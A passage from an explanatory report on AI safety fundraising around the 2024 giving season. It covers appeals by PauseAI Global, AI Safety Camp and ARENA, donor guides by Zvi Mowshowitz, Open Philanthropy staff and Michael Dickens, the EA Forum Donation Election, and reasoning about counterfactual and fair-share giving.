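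PauseAI Global, which Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, is legally separate from PauseAI US and supports national groups in more than 15 countries. Michael Dickens, a donor who wanted both organizations to have more money, asked in 2024 which he should choose. Elmore recommended PauseAI US, while admitting to bias, because most of the big AI companies were in the United States and PauseAI Global had no full-time employees and relied on volunteer leaders. PauseAI Global has since appointed a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and a small paid team, which partly addresses the concern about staffing.

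PauseAI Global had spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, and its money was due to run out in October 2026. It asked for at least $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand much faster. It pointed to a London protest with 300 participants and a conference at the European Parliament, where one member said she agreed but needed to see public support before she could act. A reader objected that the appeal barely mentioned PauseAI US, whose conduct donors would want to know about. A staff member answered that the two organizations had different leaders and that a fuller history would follow. The shortage had already affected the national groups, and PauseAI UK had funding from PauseAI Global only until the end of June 2026.

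### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is an online programme that people can fit around a job or a degree. A research lead proposes a project, and a small team of newcomers works on it for about three months. Projects range from studying the inner workings of AI models to copyright lawsuits and campaigns to slow AI down. On 23 December 2024, its organisers, Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch, asked for up to $300,000 to run the eleventh edition (*Funding Case*, 2024).

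AI Safety Camp had been short of money for some time. In their earlier *Funding Case* for the tenth edition, the organisers said they had frozen a year's salary for three staff. Over the twelve months before the new appeal they had raised $103,000: $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF speculation grants. They received nothing from SFF's main round. SFF's feedback included warm praise from one person and a general explanation that about 100 projects were competing for less money, partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationality community. Open Philanthropy was an unlikely alternative. Ellen had publicly criticised it for supporting AI companies, and wrote in the comments on the *Funding Case* that he and Linsefors would not change their research priorities to suit it.

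The organisers offered donors four levels of funding. In the table below, the total budget includes about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, and the last column shows the extra money at each level divided by the number of extra projects.

| Amount raised | Total budget | Projects | Budget per project | Cost of each added project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $36,000 | 10 | $3,600 | n/a |
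| $40,000 | $61,000 | 25 | $2,440 | $1,667 |
| $70,000 | $91,000 | 35 | $2,600 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | $321,000 | 40 | $8,025 | $46,000 |

AI Safety Camp's first funding level would have paid two organisers $18,000 each to support projects informally. The second would have paid for a proper camp, and the third for another organiser. Nearly all of the last $230,000 was for stipends of $1,000 to $1,500, so it would mostly have helped people who might have taken part anyway. The estimate was also generous, since stipends for everyone who wanted one in the tenth edition would have cost at most $142,000 for 32 projects, or about $178,000 if scaled to 40. The organisers expected 40 projects to involve at least 150 people. At that ratio, the cost per participant would have been about $650 at the second level and $2,140 at the fourth.

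*11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's Manifund appeal, shows $45,115 raised. That was enough for the second funding level, and the camp went ahead.

AI Safety Camp's alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and its projects have received $1.4 million in later grants. Several former participants wrote that without the camp they would have entered the field at least a year later. But about $305,000 of the grants appears to have gone to a project Ellen leads. The jobs also include one at OpenAI, a company the organisers consider harmful. Ellen told donors that alumni joining such companies was a reason not to give.

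The organisers had also commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. AI Safety Camp reported Arb's preliminary estimate as one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Arb concluded from surveys that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. At that rate, a new researcher would cost $6,500 to $13,000 at the second level of funding and $21,000 to $43,000 at the fourth, unless stipends greatly improved the results. The lower figures depend on organisers accepting about $30,500 each for the edition. Donors had reason to want a second opinion, because Arb grew out of conversations at the camp and two of its founders are alumni.

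Austin Chen of Manifund gave the camp $1,000 but did not understand why larger funders weren't interested. He mentioned Oliver Habryka's view that the camp's quality had been falling, disliked the polarising effect of campaigns to stop AI, and noticed that Linsefors was leaving. Linsefors replied that she was leaving because she was tired of organising. She thought Habryka's opinion was one among many, and said the camp accepted any project that met a minimum standard, so everyone would find some of them poor. Ellen said that only about five projects a year were about stopping or pausing AI, and that there were about five times as many others.

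Chris Leong, a participant who later led a project, was grateful to AI Safety Camp but wanted it to be more selective. He argued that newcomers need help judging which work matters. Linsefors answered that the camp already required an explanation of how each project would do good. The organisers seem to have partly accepted Leong's point, since in their next appeal they promised to check research assumptions more rigorously when people applied.

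That appeal was for the twelfth edition, for which the organisers wanted $126,000 to cover basic costs and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. SFF offered to match donations until the end of March 2026. In January, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* on Manifund showed a $90,000 goal, no donations, and $90,000 of the match still available. The camp's EA Forum post gave the remaining match as $50,000, which implies that donors had by then given at least $40,000 through Manifund or elsewhere.

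### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, made no public appeal for a stated sum that season, but it published an impact report on its fourth course, which ran in London in September and early October 2024. The course teaches programmers the machine learning skills they need for technical safety work. It has an optional week on fundamentals, then a week each on how models work internally, testing them for dangerous abilities, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Participants spend the last week on a project of their own.

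ARENA chose 33 people from about 350 applicants. By the end, four had full-time jobs in AI safety and another 24 were applying for one or planning to. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about ten weeks, roughly twice the length of the course. Their average confidence that the field suited them rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10. Participants reported these results themselves, mostly on the last day, and there was no comparison group. One reader asked how four people could get through a hiring process so quickly. If some of them had applied before the course, ARENA may deserve less credit for those jobs.

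Another reader complained that the report gave no costs, and doubted that a five-week course with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to discover that they did not like the work. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical programmes because it selected strictly and paid only for travel and accommodation, not stipends, but it still gave no figure. The reader who had asked about hiring pointed to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), which records a grant of £245,895, or about $318,000. If that grant alone paid for the course, the cost was about $9,600 per participant, or $80,000 per immediate job. The cost per job would fall quickly if even a few of the other 24 found work.

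AI Safety Camp cost far less per person than ARENA, but ARENA housed its participants in London for a month. Their results are harder to compare, because Arb tried to count only the researchers who owed their careers to the camp, while ARENA counted everyone who had a job.

ARENA had little reason to ask the public for money. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates the earlier award to July 2024, a month after the foundation announced it was leaving some areas, so it had not stopped supporting this kind of training. The next grant was more than three times as large. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists it as £817,200, about $1 million, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* dates it to January 2025, weeks after the giving season ended. Open Philanthropy raised the grant to £845,790 that May.

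## How donors were advised to choose among the appeals

### Guides from people who worked for large funders

A donor with $1,000 to give in December 2024 had to compare appeals from a website, a protest group and a camp for new researchers, and few donors had time to investigate them all. Zvi Mowshowitz had seen more of the field than most because he was one of the recommenders who divided SFF's money that year. He then published *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a list of groups for other donors to consider.

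In his first round, in 2021, Mowshowitz had enough money for everything he thought deserved it. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, and essentially all the applicants wanted to grow. SFF normally considered only groups that had already won at least $10,000 in speculation grants, but he still had well over 100 applications to judge, with about $1 million depending on his choices. He read most applications once and usually spent no more than an hour on the phone with even the most promising groups.

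His list sorted organisations by type of work. For each one, he rated his confidence in it and its need for money as low, medium or high. A "low" need meant less than about $250,000 and a "high" one more than about $2 million. He included only groups he could praise and warned that an omission was not a criticism.

Mowshowitz rated Lightcone high on both scales, disclosing his long-standing ties to its staff and that his own writing appears on LessWrong. He thought that losing LessWrong would be a serious mistake and that it was worth paying about $3 million a year to keep it, although Lightcone usually needed less. He also gave MIRI two high ratings, on the condition that the donor shared its view of the problem. Its "high" need rating reflected how much money it could spend well, so readers who looked only at the rating could have missed that it had two years of reserves. He gave PauseAI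 US and PauseAI Global a joint entry with medium ratings. He did not think a pause was the best policy, but he liked it when people who believed in one argued for it openly. He told readers who disagreed with the two groups that there were better places to donate.

He wanted donors to fund only what they themselves expected to work, and to spend no more time on research than the size of the gift justified. He also told them to use what they knew personally. The best of the well-known opportunities have probably been funded already, so those still seeking money may be ones that others looked at and rejected, a problem economists call adverse selection. A donor who knows of good work that the funders have never heard of avoids this problem.

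Although Mowshowitz had just spent weeks drawing marginal utility curves, he warned donors against asking only what their next dollar would do. If every donor asks only that, charities can raise more by putting their most valuable work at risk than by protecting it. Lightcone could tell donors that their money might keep LessWrong open, while MIRI, which had built up savings, could offer only faster growth. He advised donors to give partly to reward past work. This is fairer to careful organisations, but it has limits, because money given to reward a group with two years of reserves cannot help a group that will close in January.

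Mowshowitz also said he had marked down anything designed to bring people into the field, because he expected other recommenders to favour it. AI Safety Camp and ARENA both do this work, so a low mark from him would have been little evidence about their quality.

A year later, after a third round at SFF, he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had seen even more strong applications, many from groups that were outgrowing what SFF could support. Funding had grown as well, with Open Philanthropy doubling its AI safety spending that year.

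Open Philanthropy's staff published a much shorter list on 2 December 2024, *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Open Philanthropy Staff*. Its AI section had four entries:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by a former congressman, Brad Carson
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank
- the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technical experts start careers in government and policy
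- pooled funds, including the LTFF, for donors willing to leave the choice to a manager

Lightcone, MIRI, PauseAI US, AI Safety Camp and ARENA were not on the list. Their absence was weak evidence against them, since the staff said the list was not a ranking of their strongest grantees and that they had chosen many of the groups because those groups suited individual donors. They thought Horizon, for example, was among the grantees that would gain most from more varied funders, and Open Philanthropy was matching donations to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience one for one. Mowshowitz also recommended the centre, with medium confidence.

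### One donor's comparison of 28 charities

Michael Dickens, who had asked Holly Elmore to choose between the two PauseAI organisations, rejected most of the staff's advice. He reviewed 28 charities for *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), spending an hour or two on each.

Dickens thought AI was the greatest threat to human survival and that researchers were unlikely to learn how to control it in time. He compared a gift to technical research with a vote, which matters only if it decides the result. His middle guesses were that solving the problem would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Both guesses were very uncertain, so spending might still come close enough to the required sum for a donation to make the difference. Using what he called made-up numbers, he estimated that a gift to policy work was about three times as good as one to research. More pessimistic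 assumptions raised the ratio above 1,000. Research came out ahead if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government intervention. The estimate illustrates his view more than it supports it, because he had chosen policy before he built the model and said he would have changed the model if it had given a different answer.

In policy work, he preferred campaigning to writing reports and favored groups that wanted to slow AI down. He found the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's reports too vague to be useful, and thought it slightly more likely than not that the world would be better off without Horizon.

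Dickens liked Lightcone but ranked it below his favourite campaigners, and he explained why with a simple example. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point on average. If Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, it adds 2 points, while well-directed policy work is worth 5. Lightcone would have to make everything 50% better to match that. The example leaves out what each option costs, which a donor would need to know before comparing them.

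Dickens's first choice was the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a project Mikhail Samin runs alone to test which messages about AI risk persuade people. Samin later published the case against donating to Lightcone. Dickens ranked PauseAI US second, because hardly anyone else funded protests and most of the leading AI companies were American. He ranked MIRI fifth because, although he respected its leaders, he thought that talking to the general public was probably less effective than talking to policymakers. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US but only $5,000 to Samin's fund, so as not to supply too much of its budget. He had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global. The $30,000 does not appear among PauseAI US's donations on Manifund, so if he gave it, he used another route.

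One commenter thought donations to PauseAI US were harmful on balance, because the group was bad at avoiding actions that could backfire. Another argued that pressure on AI companies might do more harm than good. This commenter said that how much effort a company's executives put into safety when progress is fastest could be the most important decision, and that they might put in less if they associated the subject with their political enemies. The commenter also said Dickens had listed only cases where working inside the system had failed. Dickens agreed with this point and became less certain. But he thought the argument about executives needed too many things to be true at once, including that the safety problem was fairly easy. He did not expect protests to work either, and said he was looking for "whichever bad plan seems the least bad".

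### The EA Forum's Donation Election

The EA Forum let its users choose among charities together in a Donation Election. To stand, charities had to take part in the forum's marginal funding week, in which they explained what they would do with extra money (*Giving Season 2024 Announcement*, 2024). Users paid into a shared fund, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, matched the first $5,000.

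Voters ranked as many charities as they liked. The organisers counted first choices, removed the charity with the fewest, and passed each of its votes to that voter's next choice. They repeated this until three charities were left, then divided the pot among them in proportion to their votes. Anyone could watch the running count and vote tactically, but the organisers kept the exact deadline secret to discourage last-minute switching (*Donation Election How to Vote*).

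PauseAI US campaigned openly, and Elmore argued that a small sum would matter more to a new group than to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, its closest rival at the time, which would not shrink to one person if it lost. She also said that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". The Animal Welfare Fund could make a similar argument, because it wanted to support groups that Good Ventures had dropped. It distributed $3.7 million in 2024 and expected to find good uses for $6.3 million in 2025.

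The election drew 485 voters. The figures below come from *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024).

| Charity | First-choice votes | Voters who ranked it | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | nothing |
| PauseAI US | 43 | 166 | nothing |
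| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | nothing |

PauseAI US received more first-choice votes than two of the three winners. It lost because fewer people ranked it at all, so it had less chance of gaining votes when other charities were eliminated. It was also ranked last by ten of the 44 people who ranked every charity, twice as many as for any other charity, though these voters may not be typical.

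Some users complained that the counting method ignored most of each voter's preferences. One recounted the ballots using all the rankings and got the same three winners in a different order, so the counting rule did not cause PauseAI US's loss. Another user doubted that the result reflected the forum as a whole, since some causes might have worked harder to bring out their supporters. Third place would have paid for only about ten days of PauseAI US's work. The election was more valuable to the group as publicity. One voter who was sceptical about pausing AI made the group a first choice after listening to its appeal.

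No AI safety group won the Donation Election in 2025 either. That year, 314 people voted, and the three winners were two animal charities and the Against Malaria Foundation (*Donation Election 2025 Winners*, 2025).

### Gaps that others might fill

Many donors thought a group was probably worth funding if funders had passed it over for reasons other than quality. Dickens favoured protests partly because institutions avoid them. In the *Donation Election Discussion Thread*, one voter rated well-established charities lower because a gift to them might only replace Open Philanthropy's money.

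This reasoning works best when the donor knows why the funding gap exists. Neither Good Ventures' exit nor the recusals at SFF reflected a judgement of Lightcone's work. PauseAI US is a harder case because a funder's "political reasons" may include a belief that protests will turn politicians against AI safety, which is a judgement about whether the work does any good.

A donor also has to estimate whether someone else will fill the funding gap. Suppose a training course needs $100,000, has raised $80,000, and will do 100 units of good if it runs. A donor could give the missing $20,000 or spend it elsewhere for 30 units. The gift to the course is worth the full 100 units if nobody else would fill the gap. If someone else certainly would, the gift only frees that person's $20,000, which might do 10 units of good in its next use. The gift is therefore worth 55 units if there is a 50% chance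 that someone else would fill the gap, and 19 units if there is a 90% chance. The course is the better choice unless that chance is above about 78%.

Donors to Lightcone could not know how likely their gifts were to make a difference. One who gave $500 suspected that large donors would prevent a bankruptcy anyway, and wondered whether small gifts mattered. Open Philanthropy's matching offer raised the same difficulty, because it truly doubled a donation to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience only if Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have given the centre that money.

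### What a refusal tells a donor

PauseAI US and AI Safety Camp had both received nothing from SFF's main round, which a cautious donor might have taken as a warning. The strength of that warning depends on how often the funder turns down good projects. If half of all applicants deserve money, and a fund accepts 40% of those and 10% of the rest, an applicant it rejects still has a 40% chance of deserving money, down from 50%. Rejection from SFF's 2024 round was probably similarly weak evidence, since Mowshowitz thought that many worthwhile applicants had got nothing.

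A refusal from SFF is more informative than most because a single enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win a grant. But SFF subtracts any speculation grants from the final award, so a group that gets nothing in the main round may still have had support. AI Safety Camp had already received a $30,000 speculation grant, so it would have received nothing more even if the recommenders had awarded it $30,000 in the main round.

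Several refusals may also reflect only one funder's judgement if funders copy one another. Mowshowitz tried to pay less attention than other recommenders did to who else had said yes or no, but admitted he could not ignore it completely.

Dickens went further and generally avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it tended to pick the wrong ones. He believed it preferred respectable organisations that played down the risk of extinction and avoided conflict with AI companies. If it merely judged AI policy badly, without such a tendency, a donor could infer nothing from its grants. Dickens did not apply the rule strictly, since his top five included MIRI, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy in the past.

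### Giving a fair share

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who gave Lightcone $3,000, chose his donation without guessing what others would give. He tried to give an amount that would leave Lightcone reasonably well funded, at least for LessWrong, if everyone who used the site followed the same policy. Donors who follow this policy don't wait for someone richer to give.

About 600 people donated to Lightcone. If each had given $3,000, they would have raised $1.8 million, enough to run LessWrong but well short of the full target. They actually gave about $3,500 on average, but the gifts were very unequal, including one of $150,000 and some of $10. Most readers gave nothing. A fair share is therefore a reasonable way to decide what a user owes, but it cannot guarantee that the site survives. It is also little help in deciding what to give groups like MIRI and PauseAI US, whose donors are not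 paying for something they use.

Greenblatt did not treat it as a complete guide either. He usually gave larger sums to fewer causes, and had not decided whether to make Lightcone one of them. He thought some other options were probably better once Lightcone had raised $3 million, but the appeal closed about $900,000 short of that.
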